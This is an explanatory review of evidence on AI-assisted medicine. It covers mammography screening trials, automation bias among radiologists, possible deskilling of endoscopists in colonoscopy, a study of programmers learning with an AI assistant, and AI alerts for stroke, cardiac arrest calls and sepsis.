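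Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, counted 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The upper end is just below the limit of 1.20, so AI-supported reading passed the test for being "non-inferior", or not unacceptably worse. The interval also includes 1, so the trial did not show that AI reduces interval cancers.

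Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom the readers correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups. Sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, so it can rise even if interval cancers don't fall. With AI, readers found about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, while interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000. Most of the extra cancers would therefore probably not have appeared before the next screening. Some would have turned up later, perhaps at a more dangerous stage, and others might never have caused harm.

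Finding harmless cancers is called overdiagnosis, and it leads to unnecessary treatment. Overdiagnosis is a particular worry with in situ cancers, which have not spread beyond where they began. In the first analysis, 22 of the 41 extra cancers were in situ. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, notes that most of the extra cancers in the full trial were small, invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. The panel takes this as a sign of real benefit rather than overdiagnosis. This is encouraging, but some small invasive cancers also grow slowly, and only longer follow-up can show how many women benefited.

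### What the trial did not measure

The trial's registration, *Mammography Screening With Artificial Intelligence (MASAI)* (2021), lists ten outcomes, which do not include deaths from breast cancer or overdiagnosis. Cost-effectiveness is one of the ten, but the researchers were still working on the economic analysis in January 2026, according to Taipei Times (2026).

MASAI also tested several changes at once. The AI group had fewer second readings, and its radiologists saw risk scores and marks on some images and were told to recall the women at highest risk. The trial shows that this combination worked, but not how much each part contributed. It also did not measure how well the radiologists read mammograms without AI after getting used to it. Researchers have since studied a similar question in colonoscopy.

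All the readings took place at one centre, with one make of mammography machine. Of the 16 radiologists, 14 had more than five years' experience in breast imaging, and only those with more than two years' experience could read alone. A programme with less experienced readers might not get the same results.

MASAI shows augmentation but cannot show synergy, because no group in the trial had its mammograms read by AI alone. An earlier Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, did test AI alone. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, reports that one radiologist plus AI found 4% more cancers in that study than two radiologists did, while AI alone found 2% fewer. This suggests that adding a radiologist to the AI helped find cancers, but a full comparison would also have to count false alarms.

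### When the machine is wrong

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested how radiologists respond to bad advice. They asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. The radiologists saw a suggested grade for each image and believed it came from a new AI product, but the researchers had chosen the grades themselves. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

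Sánchez reports that inexperienced radiologists graded 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Moderately experienced radiologists scored 81.3% and 24.8%, and very experienced ones 82.3% and 45.5%. Experience helped, but even the most experienced readers were wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong.

These figures compare readers' scores with correct and incorrect advice, but don't include scores without advice. Unaided readers might have scored somewhere in between, so part of the gap may reflect help from the correct advice. A wrong grade also doesn't always mean a missed cancer, since two neighbouring grades can both lead to a biopsy. The advice was wrong in 30% of the test cases, which Sánchez considers far above the error rate of systems in clinical use.

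The second experiment used a real AI product and the errors it actually made. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tracked the eye movements of ten readers from England's NHS Breast Screening Programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers examined 60 mammograms without AI, then examined the same 60 six weeks later with prompts from Lunit's software.

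The researchers chose the test cases so that the AI missed 14 of the 40 cancers. On those 14, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. They also moved their gaze slightly less often, from 0.47 to 0.44 fixations per second. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, quotes the researchers' interpretation that readers searched less thoroughly when the AI failed to highlight the correct area.

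Another 14 mammograms were from healthy women whom the AI wrongly flagged. Readers correctly cleared 21% of these without AI and 39% with it, so the false prompts did not lead to more false alarms. As in Skitka's experiment, people can check a wrong prompt but have nothing to check when a prompt is missing.

A screening programme cannot use the fall from 71% to 39% to estimate how many cancers it would miss. The AI was wrong on 28 of the 60 cases, and two-thirds of the women had cancer, compared with fewer than one in 100 in ordinary screening. Readers in a test expect to find cancers, so they are more likely to suspect one. Without AI, they did not clear about four in five of the healthy women in the false-alarm cases, whereas the false-alarm rate in MASAI was 1.5%. The readers also had little experience with AI, and no patient's care depended on their answers.

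The bias could be smaller in practice, because real patients are at stake, or larger, if readers become complacent after long use. Neither experiment lasted long enough to show which.

Sánchez describes an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether it was labelled as coming from an AI or from a human expert. But *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026) found a difference when radiologists acted as second readers. The AI and the human first readers detected almost the same share of cancers, 83.6% and 84.3%. After the second reading, the share rose to 85.2% when the first reader was an AI and 90.7% when it was a person. The second readers may have deferred more to the AI, or the cancers it missed may have been harder for people to see.

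### How a large gain and a real bias can both be true

The MASAI trial measured results across all women, while the most alarming figures from the experiments cover only the cases where the AI was wrong. As with Skitka's aid, a tool can make people perform worse on those cases and still help overall if those cases are rare.

Suppose that 100 women in a screening programme have cancer, and that the AI marks 90 of the cancers and misses 10. Without AI, readers find 67 of the 90 and 7 of the 10, or 74 in total. With AI, the marks help them find 76 of the 90, but they find only 4 of the 10, or 80 in total. The programme finds six more cancers overall, but readers miss three that they would have found without AI. These figures are invented, but they roughly match both the sensitivity in MASAI and the drop in the NHS experiment.

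If the AI missed 35 of the 100 cancers, the proportion it missed in the NHS test set, then at the same rates of help and harm readers would find six or seven more cancers because of the AI and miss about eleven they would otherwise have found. A programme therefore needs to know how often its own AI misses cancers that its readers would have seen. MASAI could not measure this, because the researchers never ran the AI on the other group's mammograms.

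Eye-tracking also suggests that AI support helps and harms radiologists' work for the same reason. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2025) reported an experiment in which AI support made radiologists more accurate and led them to spend more of their attention on suspicious areas. This helps when the cancer is in one of those areas, but it can leave less attention for the rest of the breast.

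Lång and colleagues argued in 2023 that AI did not seem to have introduced a harmful bias, because false alarms had not increased. That is evidence only that readers were not accepting too many wrong flags. If readers had overlooked cancers because the AI did not flag them, those cancers would have appeared later as interval cancers, so the 2026 results are more informative. They make a large net harm unlikely, though they cannot rule out that the arrangement harmed some women while helping a larger number. Lång and colleagues also warned that readers might come to rely on the AI too much over time.

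Allocating readers by risk also puts the second reader where they are most useful. If every mammogram is read twice, most second readings go to women who are almost certainly healthy. The drawback is that when the AI gives a cancer a low score, the mammogram loses the second reader who might have caught it, and the one remaining reader knows the AI rated it low risk and sees no marks. Readers found six cancers at screening among the 30,464 women with scores of 1 to 7, but only following those women afterwards can show how many they missed.

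### Newer trials and results from screening programmes

Results from routine screening broadly agree with MASAI. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that cancer detection in Denmark's national programme rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 with AI. False positives fell from 2.39% to 1.63%, and reading work fell by 33.5%. In PRAIM, a German study of 463,094 women, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without, while the share of women recalled was about the same. Neither study assigned women at random, so other differences may explain part of the gain.

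Another arrangement keeps the human readers and adds a check after them. In the GEMINI study, *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (2026), the AI flagged 1,345 cases, 12.4% of the total, for an additional human review. The reviewers recalled 55 women, 11 of whom had cancer. They dismissed more than half of the cases after looking at the women's earlier mammograms, which the AI did not use. The extra review could find additional cancers, but the reviewers had to examine about 24 cases for each woman they recalled.

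Researchers have also used AI to choose women for magnetic resonance imaging (MRI). *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) reports on the ScreenTrustMRI trial, published in December 2026, which studied women whose mammograms were negative but whom an AI rated as high risk. Those who had an additional MRI scan had less than a fifth the rate of "early detection failure" of those who did not. This is good evidence for scanning the women the AI selected. To judge the selection itself, researchers would need to compare it with another way of choosing the same number of women.

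England launched a larger trial in November 2026. According to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026), it will cost £10 million and involve nearly 700,000 women over three years.

English screening centres have found that an AI may need adjusting when they start using it. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) tested a Google system on 115,973 past NHS mammograms. The system detected 54.1% of cancers, compared with 43.7% for the first human reader. These figures are low partly because the researchers also counted cancers that appeared up to 39 months later. When they ran the system at 12 sites without letting it affect care, the new mammograms differed enough from the old ones that they had to reset the threshold for flagging a case.

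A radiologist reading one mammogram at a time could easily overlook such a change. Paola Clauser, a radiologist at the Medical University of Vienna, writes in an editorial quoted by Hall that even experienced readers who are used to a good system may not notice that a software update has changed its performance. She therefore recommends that each institution regularly test its AI on a separate set of mammograms representative of its own patients.

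## Colonoscopy: better detection with the tool on, and skill with it off

Doctors called endoscopists use colonoscopy to look for bowel cancer and for adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. They pass a flexible tube with a camera to the far end of the large bowel, then inspect the lining on a screen while drawing the tube back. They can remove most adenomas during the same procedure. AI systems now analyse the video as it arrives and mark possible growths. Endoscopists usually find more adenomas with this help, but researchers disagree about how it affects the same doctors' work when the AI is off.

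### A box on live video

The software draws a coloured box around anything that looks like a polyp, a growth on the lining of the colon, and some systems also make a sound. The box appears while the camera is still pointing at the spot, so the endoscopist can look closer and usually tell within a second or so whether it contains a growth or just a fold or a bubble. Few AI tools are this easy to check. Growths that the endoscopist removes can also go to a laboratory, where a pathologist identifies them.

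The downsides of false boxes are modest. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a 2026 review, reports that the software adds roughly 10 to 35 seconds to the inspection and that endoscopists using it remove 11% to 39% more growths that turn out to be harmless. A missing box is a different problem because the doctor has nothing to check, as with an unmarked mammogram. The software also cannot mark a growth that the camera never passes over.

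### More adenomas, mostly small ones

The usual measure of endoscopists' work is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma. Patients of endoscopists with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

Sánchez reports the results of two early randomised trials. In a trial of 685 patients by Repici and colleagues, endoscopists found adenomas in 54.8% of patients examined with AI and 40.4% of those examined without it. In a trial of 1,058 patients by Wang and colleagues, the rates were 29.1% and 20.3%. Most of the gain in the Repici trial came from small adenomas. Endoscopists found adenomas of 5 mm or less in 33.7% of patients with AI and 26.5% without, and adenomas of 6–9 mm in 10.6% and 5.8%.

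Later trials have found smaller gains on the whole. *A computer-aided detection system in the everyday setting* cites pooled results from 21 trials, in which the adenoma detection rate was 44.0% with AI and 35.9% without. Its own trial, with experienced endoscopists, found no significant gain in adenomas, and neither did *Artificial intelligence assisted colorectal lesion detection in private practices*. In *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population*, the extra adenomas found with AI were mainly tiny. Endoscopists found about as many advanced adenomas, the kind most likely to become cancer, with AI as without.

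In the largest test, US veterans' hospitals randomly allocated AI devices to 42 sites and left 97 without. According to GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*, adenoma detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at the sites with AI and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at the others. The study covered more than 334,000 procedures, so there is little doubt that having AI available raises detection in ordinary practice. The sites with AI did not find significantly more cancers.

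No randomised trial has yet shown that finding the extra adenomas leads to fewer cancers. *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter to a medical journal, gives a reason to doubt that it will. A high detection rate probably used to indicate that a doctor inspected the whole lining carefully, and that care also caught dangerous growths. Software that points out tiny adenomas already in view can raise the rate without making anyone more thorough. The best evidence that AI does reduce cancers is observational. HMP Global Learning Network reports a conference presentation in which 0.11% of patients developed bowel cancer between 6 and 36 months after a colonoscopy in the AI era, compared with 0.21% before it. Other changes in care could have contributed to that fall.

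### Fewer adenomas on days without AI

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that began using AI in late 2021. The centres were in a trial that switched the AI on or off automatically by date, so their endoscopists still did some procedures without it. The researchers compared unassisted procedures from about the three months before the AI arrived with those from about the three months after. They excluded the first 100 procedures at each centre after the AI arrived, to give the doctors time to get used to it.

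The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 27.6 years' experience on average. Before the AI was introduced, they found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients, or 28.4%. Afterwards, they found them in 145 of 648 patients examined without it, or 22.4%, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusted for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower. The detection rate fell at all four centres and for most of the endoscopists, but rose for four.

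Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to AI become "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" when they work without it. They cite an experiment in which endoscopists' eyes moved less over the screen when AI was on. An endoscopist who has learned to wait for the AI's box might search less actively when the AI is off. Such a change of habit seems more likely than the loss, within three months, of an ability built up over decades.

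### Other explanations for the fall

Patients in the second period were slightly younger than those in the first, with a median age of 59 instead of 62, which would lower detection. More of them were men, which would raise it. The researchers adjusted for both, but they divided age only into under 60 and over, and they did not know why 37% of the patients had come for a colonoscopy.

A larger problem is that Poland suspended its bowel screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study, which left the centres with room for more patients from their waiting lists. The number of diagnostic procedures in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those done with AI. People from further down a waiting list may have had fewer adenomas to find. The doctors may also have been working faster, although some of the new procedures presumably replaced screening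 ones, so their total workload may have risen much less. Inspection times would have helped to settle this, but Budzyń and colleagues had no record of them.

The study also compares autumn with winter. The season may affect who comes for an examination and how busy the staff are, though adenomas grow too slowly to be affected. The study had no centres without AI, so it cannot show whether detection fell everywhere that winter.

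The date determined whether the AI was on, so doctors are unlikely to have saved the more promising patients for it. But they knew when it was off, and may have made less effort on those days because they considered the examination second-best.

A simple loss of skill does not easily explain the results with the AI on. In the second period, endoscopists using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, down from 28.4% without it in the first period. An earlier trial of the same device had found a relative gain of about 20%, which would have raised the rate to about 34%. Either the later patients had fewer adenomas, or the doctors were searching less well even with the AI on. The number of advanced adenomas per procedure hardly changed, at about 0.06 in both periods. This is weak evidence against the later patients being healthier, but there were too few advanced adenomas to be sure.

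The fall was also uneven. Among the five women endoscopists, detection dropped from 37.5% to 22.4%, while among the 14 men it went from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change that could be due to chance. The centre with the highest starting rate had the largest fall. Unusually high figures often drop when measured again, which may explain why some groups fell further than others, but this explains the fall in the overall average less easily.

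The study is therefore a reason to investigate deskilling, but it is weak evidence of how large the effect is. Its authors similarly called their work "hypothesis-generating" in a reply to letters about the study.

### What later studies found

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 procedures before, during and after a period with AI. The six experienced endoscopists found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more in 28.3% of procedures before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after it was removed. The odds of finding one afterwards were 0.93 times the odds before (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). That range excludes a fall as large as the one in the Polish study, where the ratio was 0.69, though the two studies counted different growths.

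The seven less experienced endoscopists' detection rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% without it. After adjustment for differences between the doctors, their final rate was about the same as their first. They had gained more than a year's experience by then, so ordinary learning could have hidden some loss of skill. Three of them did 25 or fewer procedures in the last period.

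Pedersen and colleagues point out that they tested doctors after they had stopped using the AI, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. A habit of waiting for the AI's box might fade once doctors no longer have the AI. If so, both results could be right. The experienced Norwegian doctors also gained nothing from the AI while they had it, so perhaps they never relied on it much.

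A Japanese hospital installed AI in half of its examination rooms and followed its endoscopists for three years. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) compared 2,356 procedures with AI and 2,356 without, and found that detection without AI did not decline and that doctors who had started with high rates improved. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an accompanying editorial, calls this reassuring, but notes that the study covered one centre, included no beginners, and had developers of the AI among its authors. The 2026 letter on detection rates points out that, in the same data, endoscopists without AI found more large adenomas and more than twice as many invasive cancers. The letter suggests that the AI's boxes may distract doctors with trivial growths. However, the hospital did not assign patients at random, and the much larger American study found no significant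 difference in cancers.

The contrary findings make a large and lasting loss of skill among experienced endoscopists less likely. There could still be a smaller loss, or one that lasts only while doctors switch between working with and without AI.

### Losing a skill and never acquiring it

The Polish endoscopists learned to find adenomas long before they had AI. An endoscopist who trains with AI from the start may never learn to find them without it and would then need to be taught, whereas practice might restore a skill that has faded.

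Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested this kind of learning with 52 programmers as part of a research programme at Anthropic, an AI developer. The participants had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks using Trio, a library of ready-made code for programs that do several things at once. None of them had used it before. All could search the web, and a randomly chosen half also had an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which could write the full solution if asked. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

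The group with the assistant finished about two minutes faster on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for the other group, and the gap was widest on questions about finding faults in code. Programmers without the assistant ran into a median of three errors during the tasks, compared with one for those who had it, and Shen and Tamkin think they learned from fixing those errors.

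From screen recordings, Shen and Tamkin identified six ways of using the assistant:

| What the programmer did | People | Average quiz score | Average time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% | 24 |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code unaided | 7 | 65% | 22 |
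| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Began with questions, then handed over the writing | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Had it repeatedly check or fix the code | 4 | 24% | 31 |

The 12 people who asked for concepts or explanations averaged about 69%, about the same as the programmers without AI. The other 12 averaged about 33%. Programmers who had the assistant find their mistakes scored lowest and took longest, so they learned less without saving time.

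The experiment randomised who had the assistant, but the participants chose how to use it. Anthropic cautions in its summary that the analysis does not show that these habits caused the differences in learning. More curious or more able programmers may simply have asked better questions. The participants also took the quiz straight after the tasks and had no job that depended on knowing Trio. GPT-4o is an old model, and programmers increasingly use AI agents that do more of the work. Shen and Tamkin expect such tools to reduce learning further.

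*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found a similar pattern with logic puzzles. People who had asked for AI help later solved 3.42 items a minute without it, compared with 3.86 for those who had not asked. Here too, people chose whether to ask, so weaker solvers may have asked more often. The study also found that judging people by their results with AI would overestimate how well they later did alone. A manager who sees only the work a junior employee finished with AI could make the same mistake.

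The evidence on trainee endoscopists is thin but less discouraging. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* pooled five trials with 3,158 patients and found that AI raised detection while it was on. It calls the effect on later unaided work the priority for future research. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, followed six endoscopists and reported better results in later procedures among those who had trained with AI. Six people are too few to be conclusive, but the result is plausible. A box shows a trainee where to look, but she still has to judge what is there, which gives her much more practice than a programmer gets from pasting in a finished solution. She may therefore learn what adenomas look like.

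### When lost skill matters

Some doctors think the worry is exaggerated. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter responding to the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) describe what happened there as "skill reallocation". If a tool reliably takes over part of a task, people practise that part less and turn their attention to something else. An endoscopist who no longer has to study every frame for small growths can concentrate on exposing the whole lining and deciding what to do about the growths. Van de Sande and colleagues compare this shift to the use of calculators and autopilots, and argue that it becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities people need when the AI is missing or misleading.

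Surgery offers a precedent for an old skill becoming much less important as new methods improve. In *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026), surgeon Nabil Chehade remembers worrying that colleagues trained in keyhole surgery would not know how to open the abdomen if something went wrong. Fifteen or twenty years later, he says, they no longer need to, because surgeons can handle many of those complications without open surgery.

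Whether colonoscopy has reached that point depends partly on how often the AI is off. The American study suggests that having AI available adds about five percentage points to detection, compared with sites that never had it. If the Polish fall of six points was entirely due to deskilling, and affects only procedures without AI, a hospital would find more adenomas than before as long as it used AI in more than about 55% of its procedures. The harm would be small at a hospital that used AI for every patient and lost it for two days a year, but a hospital with AI in only a third of its rooms could find fewer adenomas than before. This calculation counts every adenoma equally, and it would overstate the AI's benefit if doctors also searched less well with it on, which the Polish figures don't rule out.

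Doctors also need to search for themselves when the AI is working normally. In a letter published with that of van de Sande and colleagues, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov raise a concern about sessile serrated lesions, another kind of growth that can lead to cancer. These look different from ordinary adenomas, and the AI did not improve their detection in the American study, although some trials have found a gain. Levartovsky and Kopylov add that current devices do not warn doctors who withdraw the camera too quickly or leave part of the lining unseen. An endoscopist who has stopped searching actively would miss such growths.

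Checking what the AI marks takes less skill than finding what it misses. An endoscopist who has become worse at finding polyps may still recognise one inside a box. The programmers were in a worse position, because the skill they most failed to acquire was finding faults in code, which they would need to check an assistant's work.

A team also needs people who can teach. If experienced staff keep their skills but juniors never acquire them, the team may not notice until the experienced staff retire. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes accountants who had used an automated system that didn't use AI for more than a decade. When their firm removed the system, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

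Yuichi Mori, who worked on both the Polish and Norwegian studies, told Lenharo that deskilling has no established remedy. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend regular practice with the AI off, much as Bainbridge did for plant operators, and separate records of how doctors perform with and without it. The Polish centres could detect a fall in unaided performance only because their trial kept switching the AI off, and a hospital that always leaves it on has no unaided results to compare.

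## Emergency alerts: stroke scans, cardiac arrest calls and sepsis warnings

Hospitals and ambulance services use AI to watch for one kind of emergency, such as a stroke, a cardiac arrest or a dangerous infection. These tools alert people who may be busy with something else, whereas radiologists and endoscopists are already looking at the image when an AI marks something in it. An alert helps only if it leads someone to act sooner or more often than they otherwise would. In one randomised trial, stroke alerts led to faster treatment. In another, cardiac arrest alerts made little difference, although the software detected more arrests than the people who received the alerts did.

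### A blocked artery and a group message

Most strokes happen because a clot blocks an artery in the brain. If the artery is large, doctors can often remove the clot by threading a device through a blood vessel, usually from the groin. This operation, a thrombectomy, works better the sooner it starts, but it takes many people to arrange. A radiologist or neurologist has to notice the blocked artery while dealing with many other patients. Someone must then bring in the specialist who removes the clot, as well as nurses, an anaesthetist and staff to move the patient. If each person learns of the case from the one before, the delays add up.

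Martinez-Gutierrez, Kim and colleagues tested software from Viz.ai at four stroke centres in the Houston area (*Automated Large Vessel Occlusion Detection Software and Thrombectomy Treatment Times*, 2023). The scanners sent images straight to the software, which looked for a blocked large artery. Sending and analysing the images took less than five minutes on average. If the software found a blockage, it alerted the stroke team on their phones, and they could view the scan in the same app and discuss the patient in a group conversation. The whole team could learn of a suspected clot at once, in many cases before the scan had reached the hospital's image system. The thrombectomy specialist could start preparing while others were still assessing the patient.

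According to *The implementation of an artificial intelligence-based software for large vessel occlusion stroke*, the software runs alongside the usual reading of the scan and does not replace it. The compressed images on the phone let a doctor quickly see whether an alert looks plausible, but they are not meant for diagnosis.

The researchers switched the alerts on at one hospital after another, six weeks apart. They did not want to vary the alerts from patient to patient, because staff in a hurry would not have known whether to expect one. The order of hospitals was random, except that the main academic hospital went last because it had more trainees to prepare. In this design, called a stepped-wedge trial, some hospitals have the alerts while others are still waiting, which helps to separate the effect of the alerts from improvements that would have happened anyway.

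The median time from arrival to the start of thrombectomy was 100 minutes without the alerts and 88 minutes with them. After adjusting for age, sex and stroke severity, Martinez-Gutierrez and colleagues estimated that the alerts saved 11.2 minutes (95% confidence interval 4.2 to 18.2). The time between starting the scan and starting thrombectomy fell by 9.8 minutes, so most of the saving came after the scan began, when an alert could help. Patients did not receive clot-dissolving drugs significantly sooner, which makes sense because doctors can give these without knowing whether a large artery is blocked.

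With only 243 patients, the trial was too small to show whether saving those minutes prevented disability. Deaths fell from 31% to 13%, far more than an 11-minute saving could plausibly explain. Martinez-Gutierrez and colleagues were unsure why, but noted that slightly fewer patients in the alert group had clots in the internal carotid artery, which are more often fatal.

It is also unclear how much of the time saved came from the AI, because the alerts, the images on the phone and the group conversation were all introduced on the same day. Martinez-Gutierrez and colleagues say that staff may have worked faster because everyone in the group could see how the case was going. In a Dutch registry, *Effect of Workflow Improvements on Time to Endovascular Thrombectomy* found that hospitals that shared images through the cloud started treatment about 8 minutes sooner than those that did not. Hospitals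 where either the neurologist or the thrombectomy specialist could approve the operation were about 19 minutes faster than those where both had to assess the scan, though only three hospitals worked this way. Neither comparison was randomised, but both suggest that a hospital can save time by changing how people share information and make decisions.

The trial's results cover only patients who had a thrombectomy, so they do not show how often the software alerted the team about a patient with no blocked artery, or how many blocked arteries it missed.

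### Cardiac arrest calls in Copenhagen

When someone's heart stops, a bystander needs to start chest compressions within minutes. The emergency dispatcher can explain how, but first has to recognise the cardiac arrest from what the caller says. Dispatchers miss up to 25% of cases, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation*.

*Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) tested software that analysed emergency calls in Copenhagen as they happened. Every second, the software estimated the likelihood of a cardiac arrest from the conversation so far. If the estimate passed a threshold, the call entered the trial. A conspicuous alert appeared on the dispatcher's screen for a randomly chosen half of these calls, while the software recorded the alert without displaying it for the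 rest. Dispatchers could ignore an alert, but if they accepted it, they were supposed to send an ambulance and a doctor immediately.

The main analysis covered 654 calls in which a national registry later confirmed a cardiac arrest. Dispatchers recognised 296 of 318 arrests (93.1%) with the alert and 304 of 336 (90.5%) without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They took about 1.7 minutes on average to recognise an arrest in both groups. They gave chest compression instructions in 64.8% of calls with the alert and 61.9% without. Yet across all the calls the software processed, it recognised 85.0% of cardiac arrests, compared with 77.5% for the dispatchers.

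The trial could have shown only a small benefit, because it included only arrests that the software had flagged, and dispatchers recognised most of those without help. The software therefore seems to have flagged mainly arrests that people also find easy to recognise. Even if dispatchers had accepted every alert, recognition would have risen by only 9.5 percentage points, less than the 10 points the researchers had planned the trial to detect. The results are compatible with anything from a fall of about two points to a rise of about seven.

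The dispatcher who received the alert was also already on the call that the software was analysing. The software raised the alert about 83 seconds into the call on average. Dispatchers recognised the arrest 20 seconds after the alert when they could see it, and 22 seconds after it when they could not. They seem to have continued with their questions and reached their own conclusion at about the same speed either way.

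The dispatchers had some reason to trust their own judgement. Only 17.8% of the software's alerts were correct, compared with 55.8% of the dispatchers' own suspicions. But most false alerts would not have led to extra ambulances, because dispatchers sent the full emergency response to about two-thirds of those calls anyway. If they had seen and accepted every alert during the trial, they would have recognised 54 more arrests and sent 1,519 more ambulances, an increase of 2.7%. That is about 28 more ambulances for each extra arrest recognised. An ambulance service might well accept this if it could spare the crews.

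Blomberg and colleagues mainly blame the dispatchers' reluctance to follow the alerts, and write that they should have trained the dispatchers more. The same dispatchers also handled both groups of calls, so they may have learned from the alerts to recognise arrests better without them, which would have narrowed the difference between the groups.

### Two warning systems for sepsis

In sepsis, the body damages its own organs as it responds to an infection. Early treatment saves lives, but the first signs are easy to confuse with those of other illnesses. In 2018, Epic Systems, a company that makes electronic health records, released a model that calculates a sepsis risk score from a patient's record. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

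*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested the Epic sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays, 7% of which involved sepsis. When comparing a patient who developed sepsis with one who did not, the model gave the sepsis patient the higher score 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* reports that, at the standard alert threshold, the model flagged 33% of sepsis cases and only 12% of its alerts were correct. At these rates, about 70 patients in 1,000 hospital stays would have sepsis. The model would flag 23 of them and miss 47, and it would also flag about 170 patients without sepsis.

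Epic had reported much better results. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the 2021 researchers says Epic's analysis was not wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes, which are too imprecise to show when a patient became ill.

Even a correct alert could arrive too late to be useful. The model used antibiotic orders as one of its signs of sepsis, so a doctor could suspect sepsis, prescribe antibiotics and then receive an alert. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, a 2026 commentary, reports that the model's success at identifying high-risk patients was 87% overall, 63% using only data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and 53% using only data from before they ordered a blood culture.

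In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which hospitals can adjust to their own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested both versions on 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems. When each version was set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13–26% of the patients flagged by the new version had sepsis, compared with 7–14% for the old one. The new version typically flagged these patients 1.4 to 7.1 hours before clinicians first ordered a relevant test or antibiotic. But the score needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 at one health system to 37 at another, so a hospital cannot simply copy another's threshold. In August 2025, Epic said 95 organisations were using the new version and more than 100 still had the original.

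The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), developed at Johns Hopkins, had a better response from staff. After feedback from clinicians, its designers made it wait for a sign of organ trouble before sending an alert, which gives up some warning time in exchange for fewer false alerts. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* reports that TREWS produced 31,591 alerts at five hospitals over two years, about one for every 15 patient visits. Clinicians recorded an assessment for 89% of them, including 73% within three hours, and confirmed sepsis in 38% of those they assessed. By contrast, the 2026 commentary reports that staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of their Epic alerts in 2023.

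The commentary also credits TREWS with fewer deaths and faster antibiotics. The researchers did not randomise the alerts, which weakens this evidence. They compared patients whose alerts clinicians assessed promptly with patients whose alerts waited longer. Staff may respond faster when a ward is quiet or the diagnosis is obvious, and those patients might have done better anyway.

A randomised trial in Thailand gives firmer support for sepsis alerts in general. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* reports that 68% of sepsis patients in the alert group received antibiotics within an hour of reaching the emergency department, compared with about 60% of those given standard care.

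### What happens after a hundred alerts

| System | Correct alerts per 100 | False alerts per 100 | Who or what decided that an alert was correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copenhagen call software | 18 | 82 | National registry of cardiac arrests |
| Epic sepsis model, version 1 | 12 | 88 | Researchers' criteria, applied to records |
| Epic sepsis model, version 2 | 13–26 | 74–87 | Researchers' criteria, applied to records |
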